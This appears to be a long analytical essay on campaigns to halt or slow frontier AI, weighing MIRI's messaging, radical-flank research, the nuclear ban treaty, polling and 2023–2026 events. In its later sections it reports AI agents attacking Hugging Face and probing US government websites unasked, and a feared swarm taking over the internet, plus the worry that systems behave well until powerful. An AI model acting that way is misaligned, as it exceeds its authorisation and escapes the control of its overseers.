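Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, defended the people behind the bill in the discussion of *A case for courage*. He said the ones he knew were quite willing to call it ridiculous that AI companies had no constraints to reduce extreme risks. He thought the bill was good on its merits, though far short of everything he would want. He also thought a stricter bill would have been less likely to pass. By his account, the drafters believed in what they asked for and were open about why.

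Soares objected that if you think a car is heading for a cliff, you shout "stop" rather than propose a talk about "gravity risks". He also pointed out that the drafters had left the looming threat of extinction out of the bill. Shlegeris has the stronger argument about honesty, because a bill is a set of rules and needn't contain its drafters' forecasts. Soares's complaint is stronger if the drafters also left extinction out when they explained the bill to legislators.

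Part of their disagreement came from how certain people are about the risk. Soares suspected that experts who argue among themselves about whether it is 25% or 90% sound vague to officials and forget to mention that they all find the situation reckless. Shlegeris doubted that the effect was large. Another reader said that someone who puts the risk at 25% can't honestly just tell officials that AI development should stop, because a badly designed stop could make things much worse. The reader compared this to the Iranian leftists who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's rule and got something they hadn't wanted. But the reader also wished that nobody were building such systems, admitted to sometimes leaving this out, and was trying to say it more often. Mentioning that wish seems a fair standard for moderates, who can say they wish companies would stop while opposing a particular way of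 stopping them.

Soares agreed that nobody should pretend to be surer than they are. One reader, who rejected the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, suggested that people state without embarrassment whatever they are confident of, such as that the threat is real and society should do more about it. Shlegeris added that speakers shouldn't treat a claim as obvious if it isn't obvious to their audience.

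### The 1.5°C target

In 2024 governments were still officially committed to limiting global warming to 1.5°C, a target most climate experts expected the world to miss. That May the *Guardian* published a survey of lead authors and review editors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. Of the 843 it contacted, 380 took part, according to Table.Media's *Survey* (2024). Only 6% of respondents thought warming would stay within 1.5°C, and almost 80% expected at least 2.5°C, according to The Irish Times' *Global temperatures to rise at least 2.5 degrees this century* (2024).

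Some climate leaders responded that the target could still be met. In a *Guardian* report, reposted on Slashdot as *World is On Edge of Climate Abyss, UN Warns*, they said it was hanging by a thread and only an extraordinary change of pace could save it. Keeping the target also gives the public a fixed standard for judging governments. If negotiators replaced it with 2°C as soon as it looked out of reach, they would reward governments for delay and might have to loosen the target again later.

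The case for dropping the 1.5°C goal is that officials may lose the public's trust, or persuade people that matters are under control, if they keep announcing a goal that hardly any expert expects them to reach. A city that plans its flood defences for 1.5°C of warming will also be poorly protected at 2.5°C, and scientists in the survey said that massive preparations to protect people from climate disasters were now critical.

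Governments can avoid both dangers by keeping 1.5°C as a statement of what they should have done and publishing a realistic forecast beside it for planners. A campaign for a halt can likewise keep its demand and publish its odds of success. But governments that aim for 1.5°C and hold warming to 1.8°C still do a lot of good, because each fraction of a degree avoided reduces suffering, as the scientists in the survey stressed (The Daily Climate, *Global warming predictions exceed critical 1.5C threshold*). MIRI thinks a weakened halt might save nobody, so its supporters have more reason than climate campaigners to care about the chance of complete success, and a stronger claim to be told MIRI's estimate of it.

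One of Leahy and Alfour's readers drew a different lesson from climate politics. The reader thought scientists had helped by saying publicly that climate change was real, but that pressing them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt the cause. Similarly, AI experts might have a duty to tell the public how dangerous they think AI is, but no duty to support a pause. That is reasonable for experts who are unsure about a pause, but not for those who already want one and advise officials on what to do.

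### Would supporters feel deceived?

Campaigners can test their own honesty by asking whether their private estimate of the odds would contradict what they have led supporters to expect. Supporters who knew about bad odds all along may still be upset by them, but they haven't been deceived.

A campaign that hides its low odds of success denies supporters the chance to decide whether to back it, even if they share its aim of saving humanity. *Let the lie come into the world, even dominate the world* compares this to robbing a bank, giving the money to a friend and saying you won it at poker. The money may help your friend, but you have taken away their chance to refuse it. If donors knew the odds, some would still pay for a one in fifty chance of a halt, while others would rather fund alignment research or spend the money on their children.

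The test also applies to a group's reasons. A PauseAI worker who joined the discussion of Soares's essay had once hoped to recruit people for any reason and let them come to worry about extinction later. PauseAI's material reached a Facebook group of about 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, but none of them took it up. The worker now thinks PauseAI should lead with extinction in everything it does, mainly because the other approach failed. Honesty was another reason, since an artist who had joined to protect copyright could fairly have felt used on finding that the organisers cared mostly about something else.

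The same test applies to moderates when they lobby legislators. Suppose a senator backs a reporting law because she thinks it will make AI safe, then learns that the advocates in her office privately expected it to change almost nothing. She has been misled about how much the law was likely to achieve, which is what she most needed to know. She would have no complaint if she had backed it as a useful first step and it turned out to be only that. If campaigners on either side are reluctant to disclose their odds because they would lose supporters, the supporters they would lose are the ones who most need to know those odds.

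## Does an extreme demand cost credibility or shift the debate?

A campaigner who is honest about the odds still needs people to believe the forecast. Few officials can check a forecast of extinction themselves, so they rely largely on how much they trust the person making it. An extreme demand may reduce that trust, but it may also make milder proposals look reasonable. Either effect could matter as much as the campaign's small chance of winning a halt.

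### Forecasts nobody can check yet

When MIRI published its communications strategy in 2024, Matthew Barnett (who is not the Barnett on MIRI's governance team) praised its frankness and replied just as frankly. He thought several people at MIRI put the chance of human extinction this century above 80% if the world didn't pause, whereas he put it below 20%. He found their case hard to answer because it relied on analogies and said very little about what would happen before extinction. He argued that a model that justified such confidence about the outcome should also yield new predictions about the years beforehand, which others could use to judge the model. He knew of no major prediction of this kind that MIRI had got right in twenty years.

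Yudkowsky usually answers that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps that lead to them. Readers offered examples. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed within an hour. A chess player can't predict the moves of the program Stockfish but can predict that it will win.

Barnett replied that chemists can predict where a reaction will end because they have strong evidence that chemicals settle into an equilibrium, but that he had seen no comparable evidence about advanced AI. The chess example assumes that AI is a single player that wants to win, that humanity is another, and that winning means killing everyone, which are the points in dispute. One reader mentioned Leonardo da Vinci, who guessed from watching birds that people would fly, long before anyone had a working design. Barnett thought arguments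 like this could show that superintelligence is possible and dangerous, but not that it is more than 80% likely to kill everyone.

Another reader took a position between the two. A climate forecast for 2100 doesn't give tomorrow's weather, but it does cover 2040 and 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can't tell you its colour but can say where it will appear next month. By the same standard, which seems fair, MIRI needn't predict everything its critics ask about, but its theory should imply something about the years before the catastrophe. MIRI could reply that a correct theory might have no visible consequences until it was too late to act. That would be bad luck for MIRI, but officials would still have no way to tell its theory from a mistaken one.

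Daniel Kokotajlo defended MIRI on different grounds. He thought it was a mistake to call a theory unfalsifiable without comparing it to a rival. If MIRI and its critics expect the same events until the last moment, nothing before then can test one theory against the other, and critics can't hold that against MIRI alone. They can still say they found its theory unlikely to begin with. A reader objected that "Jesus will come again" and "Jesus will not come again" are not equally testable, since only the second could be refuted tomorrow. Kokotajlo answered that every day without a second coming is slight evidence against the first. Each day without a catastrophe is likewise slight evidence against a forecast of doom, but this evidence builds up too slowly to help an official who has to decide this year.

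The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued more sharply that if events have made MIRI more confident, different events would have made it less confident, so its theory must predict something. If the theory predicts nothing, Turner argued, MIRI had no reason to become more confident when language models succeeded. MIRI did say that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some of its staff more pessimistic, though mainly about how soon dangerous AI could arrive. One reader replied that people can also learn by reasoning, as mathematicians do. Another had grown more pessimistic after seeing how badly other researchers reasoned about alignment, and predicted from this that the field would continue to lack a clear theory of alignment.

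Predictions like that could earn MIRI some trust, but only if MIRI also risks losing some when they turn out wrong. Suppose an official gives MIRI's view a 20% chance of being right. MIRI names an event that it thinks is 70% likely within two years and that its critics think is 35% likely. If the event happens, the official should raise her estimate to 33%, and if it doesn't, she should lower it to 10%.

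Barnett said he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had repeatedly published detailed forecasts for the next few years. Yet Kokotajlo considered his views similar to MIRI's but less extreme. He thought literal extinction was less than 50% likely, but put the chance of something comparably bad above 50%. A pessimist can therefore answer much of Barnett's complaint by publishing dated forecasts, without softening the demand. Kokotajlo thought MIRI was already better about this than the average intellectual, though he believed he and Barnett both had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky.

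Some critics think Yudkowsky has a poor record of predictions. One reader complained that he had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI by hand, had mocked the neural networks that later succeeded, and had played down the importance of computing power. This complaint is hard to square with the charge that he makes no testable claims. If events refuted his earlier views, those views were testable, and critics would need to show how much his present argument depends on them. Another reader thought the core worries remained, and that optimists had given assurances that the future would be fine but no good picture of it.

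### What if alignment seems to be going well?

Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates who also favours a pause, saw a different danger in MIRI's approach. Yudkowsky had written that today's civilisation would fail to align AI in 30 to 50 years of hard work, partly because it couldn't tell real alignment research from bogus work. Dai pointed out that if this was true, policymakers couldn't tell that Yudkowsky was right either. He asked why MIRI rested so much of its case on the difficulty of alignment when there were other reasons to slow down.

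Dai was less sure than Yudkowsky that alignment is so hard. He could imagine progress within a few years that was either real or fake in a way most people couldn't detect. In either case, he feared that MIRI and groups close to it would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen when they turned to other dangers.

People were already citing apparent progress in alignment against Yudkowsky in 2023. He had claimed that AI's abilities were running vastly ahead of alignment. A reader of his *TIME* article objected that, according to OpenAI, GPT-4 was better aligned than GPT-3. Another replied that a system might behave well until it became powerful enough to do otherwise. If that is right, good behaviour in weaker systems is poor evidence of how stronger ones will behave, but it will still reassure people who don't know the argument.

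A reader called orthonormal replied to Dai that MIRI should say what it believes. If real progress on alignment proves MIRI wrong, orthonormal argued, the public should trust it less on other subjects too and put more trust in the organisations that judged the matter better. A MIRI staff member had already drafted almost the same reply. MIRI would rather argue openly that some progress was illusory, and admit that real progress weakened the case for a halt, than switch to an argument it found less important.

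This is a good answer if the progress is real, because an organisation that arranges its message so that no discovery can embarrass it is asking for trust it hasn't earned. The answer is weaker if the progress is fake. Suppose impressive results would appear 90% of the time if alignment is manageable and 60% of the time if it isn't. An official who sees such results should raise her estimate that alignment is manageable from 50% to only 60%. If newspapers announce that researchers have solved the problem, she may raise it to 90% and stop listening to MIRI, even if MIRI is right.

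The answer also doesn't help others who want a pause. Dai worried that MIRI's errors could discredit them all by association. He put the chance of catastrophe from failed alignment at about 50%, and thought that even if alignment succeeded, there was about a 50% chance that humanity would lose most of its potential in some other way. The combined risk is about 75%, and solving alignment would reduce it only to about 50%. Dai would therefore still want a pause if a breakthrough proved MIRI wrong, but by then the public might have lost interest in people who ask for one.

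As a partial remedy, the MIRI employee suggested relying on claims that officials can check more easily. Officials can find out that nobody has solved alignment, that researchers don't agree on how to solve it, and that many leading figures see a serious chance of failing to solve it in time. They would find it much harder to establish that a solution is generations away. But the employee didn't want to emphasise the danger of bad people controlling AI more, because governments that fear this may decide to build AI first. MIRI could also say in advance which results would change its mind, so that it could refer to that standard when dismissing other results as illusory.

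### The *TIME* article

On 29 March 2023, TIME published Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He had refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He demanded instead a worldwide moratorium that would require governments to shut down the large computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and set a limit on training and lower it as algorithms improved.

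He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, others should enforce the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also argued that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such an exchange if that was necessary to stop large training runs.

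Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten to nuke countries that wouldn't stop their research. He had not proposed this. Two days later, he explained that he meant a conventional strike on a data centre, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and might retaliate. He still opposed the first use of nuclear weapons. The headline was closer to what he wrote, because he had ranked an AI catastrophe as worse than nuclear war. Vice also revived an old story about Yudkowsky banning discussion of a thought experiment from his forum, which gave readers interested in his policy proposal a reason to think he was odd.

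Some people who understood the proposal still objected to it. One reader of the TIME article knew of no treaty that allowed its members to attack a country that had neither joined nor attacked first. Yudkowsky accepted that such a policy would be extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 strike on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. The reader thought Israel had made the right decision, but replied that the strike wasn't a precedent because it was unlawful and no treaty had authorised it. Another reader, who put the risk of ruin at about 1%, thought nearly everyone would find the proposal "deranged" at that risk but would support it if the risk were 50%. How extreme a demand sounds depends largely on how likely people think catastrophe is, and most magazine readers don't share Yudkowsky's forecast.

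Yudkowsky defended his bluntness by arguing that every law ultimately rests on force, and that people can't judge whether a treaty is worth having if its supporters hide what enforcing it might require. Even a reader who opposed bombing data centres sympathised with him for speaking plainly. His argument is a good reason to mention military force, but not necessarily in the words he chose. The treaty that MIRI's researchers later drafted also lets governments disrupt a rogue project as a last resort, but in diplomatic language. MIRI could therefore keep an extreme demand without repeating the phrases that critics used in headlines.

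MIRI's communications manager, who had helped to edit the article before joining the staff, later called the wording about airstrikes a mistake. Nobody involved had anticipated the reaction, and they would probably have made the meaning clearer if they had. MIRI still regarded the article as a success, reporting that it was *TIME*'s most visited page for a week and that its reception had been a pleasant surprise. A journalist also raised it at a White House press briefing. Some of that attention may have come from the wording about airstrikes, and nobody can say how much a milder version would have attracted.

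One survey did measure the article's effect on ordinary readers. In April 2023, for the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, researchers questioned 350 Americans before and after showing each of them one of seven articles and videos, with 50 people per item. Among those who read Yudkowsky's article, the average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction rose by 11 percentage points, the largest increase of the seven. Another *TIME* article on the same danger, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, raised it by about four points. But both articles raised readers' concern by 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

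The survey gives no sign that the passage about airstrikes stopped readers from taking the danger seriously. But it had no control group, and people who have just read a frightening article can guess what the researchers hope to hear. With only 50 readers per item, chance could also explain some of the differences between articles. The figures also don't show whether readers trusted Yudkowsky more or less afterwards, or whether his notoriety harmed other campaigners.

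### Radical tactics and radical demands

Yudkowsky's supporters had hoped that his article would help other people. One didn't expect governments to adopt the moratorium soon, but thought the article might make later steps easier because it spelled out how much was needed. Sociologists call a version of this the radical flank effect, the influence that a movement's most demanding members have on support for its moderates. The effect is positive if the moderates look sensible by comparison and negative if the public judges the whole movement by its radicals.

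*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in all, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, and whether it had a radical agenda. When the other group used radical tactics, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more, although its description hadn't changed. A radical agenda did not produce this effect.

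That last result is the most relevant one for MIRI, which makes a radical demand through books, articles and meetings with officials. The experiments give it little reason to expect that asking for a halt will make moderate groups more popular. There was also no sign that a radical agenda harmed moderates in the way Dai feared. But participants read about two clearly separate groups. An official who hears about extinction from MIRI and about incident reports from somebody else may not know or care that they are different organisations.

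Some evidence suggests that demands alone can have a similar effect. In *Centrist by Comparison* (2017), the political scientist Gabor Simonovits reported survey experiments in which an extreme position made a more moderate one on the same side look closer to the centre. This is consistent with the hope that a call for a halt could make licensing look mild, but it concerns only how people perceive a position. It doesn't show that they would then support licensing or that a legislature would pass it.

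*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek and colleagues, 2024) reports a radical flank effect outside the laboratory. The researchers surveyed about 1,400 British adults before and after the campaign group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to feel closer to Friends of the Earth.

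The researchers couldn't observe what would have happened without the protest, so other events may have contributed to the increase, such as the United Nations' annual climate summit, held the same month. The increase was also small, and it was in support for an organisation rather than for a law.

Just Stop Oil is close to MIRI's opposite. It blocked roads, but its main demand, that the government license no new oil and gas projects, was well within ordinary politics. Its experience is therefore better evidence of what would happen if AI campaigners blocked roads than of what happens when they ask for a halt. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found across six experiments that radical tactics, such as blocking highways or vandalising property, reduced support for the movements that used them. Moderate groups might benefit from another group's radical tactics,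 but only if the public can tell the groups apart.

### Asking for more than you expect to get

For negotiators, a simpler reason to start with a large demand is that the other side may then agree to a smaller one. Cialdini and colleagues tested this in *Reciprocal Concessions Procedure for Inducing Compliance* (1975). They stopped students on a university campus and asked some to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. After the students refused, the same person asked whether they would take a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. Half of them agreed, compared with 17% of the students asked only about the zoo.

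The researchers thought that people feel obliged to return a concession. To check this, they included a group who heard the large request described but never had to refuse it. In a second experiment, one person made the large request and another then made the small one.

| Experiment | Large request refused, then small one from the same person | Small request only | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
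| First | 50% agreed | 17% | 25%, after only hearing about the large request |
| Second | 56% agreed | 32% | 11%, when a different person made the small request |

Both experiments were small, with 24 students per group in the first and about 20 in the second. Genschow and colleagues repeated the first with about 400 people in Germany (*Does Social Psychology Persist Over Half a Century?*, 2021) and again found that people who had refused the large request were more likely to agree to the small one.

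The second experiment is discouraging for anyone who hopes MIRI's demand will help other organisations. When a different person made the smaller request, students were less likely to agree than if nobody had asked them for anything beforehand. The groups were small, so the apparent harm could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. Making a large request first might still help MIRI itself, which asks for a halt and offers the off-switch as a fallback. There is less reason to think that a senator who has just refused MIRI will feel she owes something to another group that asks for incident reports.

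Even MIRI shouldn't expect much from making an extreme demand and then retreating to a smaller one. A 1998 review by O'Keefe and Hale found a small average effect that depended on the same person making the second request soon after the first. A later review by Feeley, Anker and Aloe (2012) found that the method made people more likely to agree to a request but not reliably more likely to carry it out. A legislator has months to reconsider, and companies lobby her throughout. She also has no reason to feel that a group has done her a favour by dropping a demand that had no chance of being met.

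The method also fits poorly with MIRI's approach to honesty. A negotiator who asks for two years to get an afternoon doesn't want the two years, whereas MIRI says nothing short of a halt is enough. If officials came to see MIRI's demand as an opening bid, they would discount its forecast of catastrophe too.

### A ban without the countries that matter

In July 2017, 122 countries voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use them. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations, and the campaigners knew that none would join. The treaty is a better comparison for a halt than most protests are, because its supporters pursued a radical demand by conventional methods such as lobbying diplomats, organising conferences and drafting a text.

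The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017, didn't expect that year's Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to remove any warheads soon. It wanted to make the weapons shameful first and get rid of them later. It pointed to the 1997 treaty against landmines, which had changed the behaviour of some countries that never joined. Campaigners also hoped that banks would stop lending to companies that make nuclear weapons, and that voters in countries under American protection would press their governments to sign.

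The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came into force in January 2021, and more than 70 countries had joined by 2025. But no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute reported in 2025 that nearly all nuclear-armed states were still modernising their arsenals. Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands sent observers to the members' first meeting in 2022, but Germany stayed away from the third in 2025. Some investors withdrew their money from companies that make nuclear weapons. The Dutch pension fund ABP, for example, announced in 2018 that it would sell its holdings in them, though it is hard to say how much the treaty influenced that decision.

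The public has been friendlier to the nuclear ban treaty than governments have. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons surveyed about 1,200 Americans for *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022). Most supported the treaty, but support fell when they read arguments against it. High poll support for a halt may likewise fall once a government or industry first seriously opposes it.

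Opponents had warned that the ban would damage the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. Moderates fear the same kind of side effect from a demand for a halt. So far, such damage to the treaty is hard to find. The 2022 conference to review it ended without agreement, but that was because Russia objected to a passage about a Ukrainian nuclear power station. In this case, an unachievable demand made through ordinary diplomacy seems to have done little visible harm to the more modest effort.

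The benefits carry over less well to AI. Stigma works slowly and can reverse. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. Opponents of nuclear weapons may be able to wait decades if deterrence holds, but MIRI doesn't believe superintelligence is that far away. An AI treaty signed by 122 countries without the United States or China wouldn't cover the most dangerous projects. It could still do some good by restricting where companies put data centres, or by giving campaigners in those two countries a precedent to cite.

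### Testing messages about extinction

Some critics of MIRI's message expect it to fail for psychological reasons. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that people avoid reminders of their own death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle to engage with information unconnected to their lives. If so, a campaign that opens by warning that everyone will die will lose much of its audience before it reaches its demand, and would do better to describe harms people can imagine happening to them.

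Others worry that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. People remained much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

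A group asking for laws on present harms probably doesn't lose public sympathy when MIRI warns about extinction. This is the best evidence available on that side effect, because the researchers assigned the headlines at random and had a large sample. But reading a headline is much weaker exposure than a campaign, and the experiments measured concern rather than support for a halt. They also don't show whether legislators with limited time would still attend to both present harms and extinction risk.

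Wilson tested a three-minute message about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% of respondents said they were more concerned, including 21% who were much more concerned, and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation of AI. These figures rely on people's own reports of how far they had changed, and someone who has just read a warning may feel that "more concerned" is the expected answer. Comparing them with people who had read something else would give a better estimate. The result also concerns regulation in general, which is much easier to support than a halt.

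These surveys can't show whether people avoid messages about death, because the participants had agreed to take part, while people at home are free to stop reading. The traffic to Yudkowsky's article suggests that many people don't avoid such messages, though the visitors may have come to argue with it or laugh at it. Researchers could test this by offering people a choice of headlines and recording which ones they open.

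Events may also raise awareness more than any message does. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* found that awareness was rising faster than in the previous two years. Its author suspected that this was due to faster progress in AI and a summer of heavily covered incidents involving rogue AI, but cautioned that there were too few surveys to be sure of the trend. If that explanation is right, a campaigner's choice of words before an incident may affect whom people turn to afterwards more than how many people worry.

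ControlAI's briefings of British parliamentarians are the nearest thing to a test on lawmakers. Nearly half of those briefed who were not already on its side signed its statement, so frank talk of extinction evidently does not stop a meeting from succeeding. This is useful evidence against the advice to avoid the subject, but the parliamentarians who accepted a meeting may have been unusually receptive, and nobody briefed a comparable group about fraud or bioweapons instead. The statement also did not ask for a worldwide halt, so the signatures are weak evidence of how parliamentarians would have responded to that request.

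ControlAI or a similar organisation could test this cheaply. It could randomly divide the 650 members of the House of Commons into two groups and send both the same warning, but ask one group for a halt and the other for licensing. If 20% of one group and 10% of the other agreed to a meeting, the difference would be too large to put down to chance. The experiment could also measure whether members who had been asked for a halt were more or less willing to meet a moderate organisation a month later, which none of the existing studies has measured.

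## How likely is a halt? The record since 2023

Between March 2023 and November 2026, scientists, company heads and members of Congress called for AI development to slow down or stop, but no government ordered either. Some of the later calls came from people who had dismissed the idea in 2023, so the chance of a halt has probably risen. But most of these people want something much weaker than MIRI does.

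### Three public statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published the open letter that Yudkowsky refused to sign. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training anything more capable than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories warned that competition would push companies to cut corners on safety. No leading company paused. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

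Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind could sign it because it didn't call on them to stop anything. Governments responded faster than they had to the letter. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, and in November 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that expressed concern about catastrophic risks. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. Roussel and colleagues rightly see this as evidence that experts' alarm can become state policy, but little of this policy was binding, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

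The October 2025 superintelligence statement, also from the Future of Life Institute, came closer to MIRI's position. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded that a ban in one country would give China an enormous advantage. The statement didn't propose that one country act alone, but it didn't explain how to get other countries to join a ban.

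### From stopping to pacing

In June 2026 Anthropic said the world would benefit from having a way to slow or temporarily stop work on frontier AI. Quartz reported that the company was worried about AI systems that could design their own successors. The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Fortune (2026) reported that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

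Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should start slowing down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet.

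He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access much like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped to gain an extra year or two for alignment research before models reached critical levels of ability. He still thought the 2023 proposal had "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much, and he compared trying to make them safe to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

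Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the call by Anthropic's CEO to slow AI development, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. The investor David Sacks questioned the CEO's motives. TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* reported that other critics thought the rules he wanted would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta instead argued that companies would be safer if they spent most of their computing power on serving people rather than on racing towards self-improving AI.

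The people asking for restraint had become more powerful since 2023, but they were asking for less. An extra year or two could be very valuable to someone who thinks alignment is fairly hard, but someone who shares MIRI's forecast would expect it only to delay the catastrophe, unless governments used the time to agree on a halt.

OpenAI had already shown that a company can stop for a while. In August, before it released GPT-6 Astra, it paused training on the model for a little more than two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. In late September it paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed American government websites, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI gave up valuable time without a law forcing it to, despite impatient investors and close rivals, which counts against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. But it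 could choose when to stop and restart without anyone else's consent, and its August pause ended in a product launch. A halt would require governments to trust that their rivals had stopped, and a pause inside one company is weak evidence that governments would do so.

### What governments have done

On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Each developer agreed to have outside evaluators in its laboratories, among other obligations, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). That is close to Amodei's first step. But the accord is voluntary and unenforceable, and it covers how companies check their models, not how fast they build them. The Townhall columnist praised it partly because it avoided a complete stop.

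Trump openly opposes anything stronger. In November he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his preferred word for AI in general. He called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people had to watch, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

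His administration can restrict an AI company when it wants to. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. The order restricted access to finished models and left the company free to train new ones, so it wasn't a halt or even a slowdown. But it suggests that the main obstacle to a domestic halt is the president's unwillingness to order one.

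Some members of Congress want to halt AI development by law. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also stop the development of other advanced AI until a new regulator had written rules. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari called for both a pause and a ban, and said they couldn't wait until 2027. Republicans lost ground in that month's midterm elections, but a bill still needs either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Even if it passed, it would bind only the United States.

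In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Officials had still not settled the details when the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government put this in a written statement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that their dispute over advanced chips also remained unresolved, and that the two men were expected to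 meet again in Miami in December.

China's leaders sound more willing than Trump. At the same meeting Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, and MIRI has compiled similar official Chinese statements dating back to 2017. Xi risks little by making such offers while Washington refuses them, and China hasn't slowed its own companies. Still, the offers weaken the argument that an American president who wanted a halt would have nobody to negotiate with.

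### What voters want

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but their support for a halt depends heavily on how pollsters ask. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). El Balad's *استطلاع* reported on a Quinnipiac University poll, published after the White House accord, in which 30% wanted powerful AI development to pause until somebody could assess its safety, 47% wanted it to slow down for that purpose, 14% wanted the current pace and 5% wanted it faster. More than three quarters therefore wanted a pause or a slowdown, but the question didn't mention an international halt that might last for decades.

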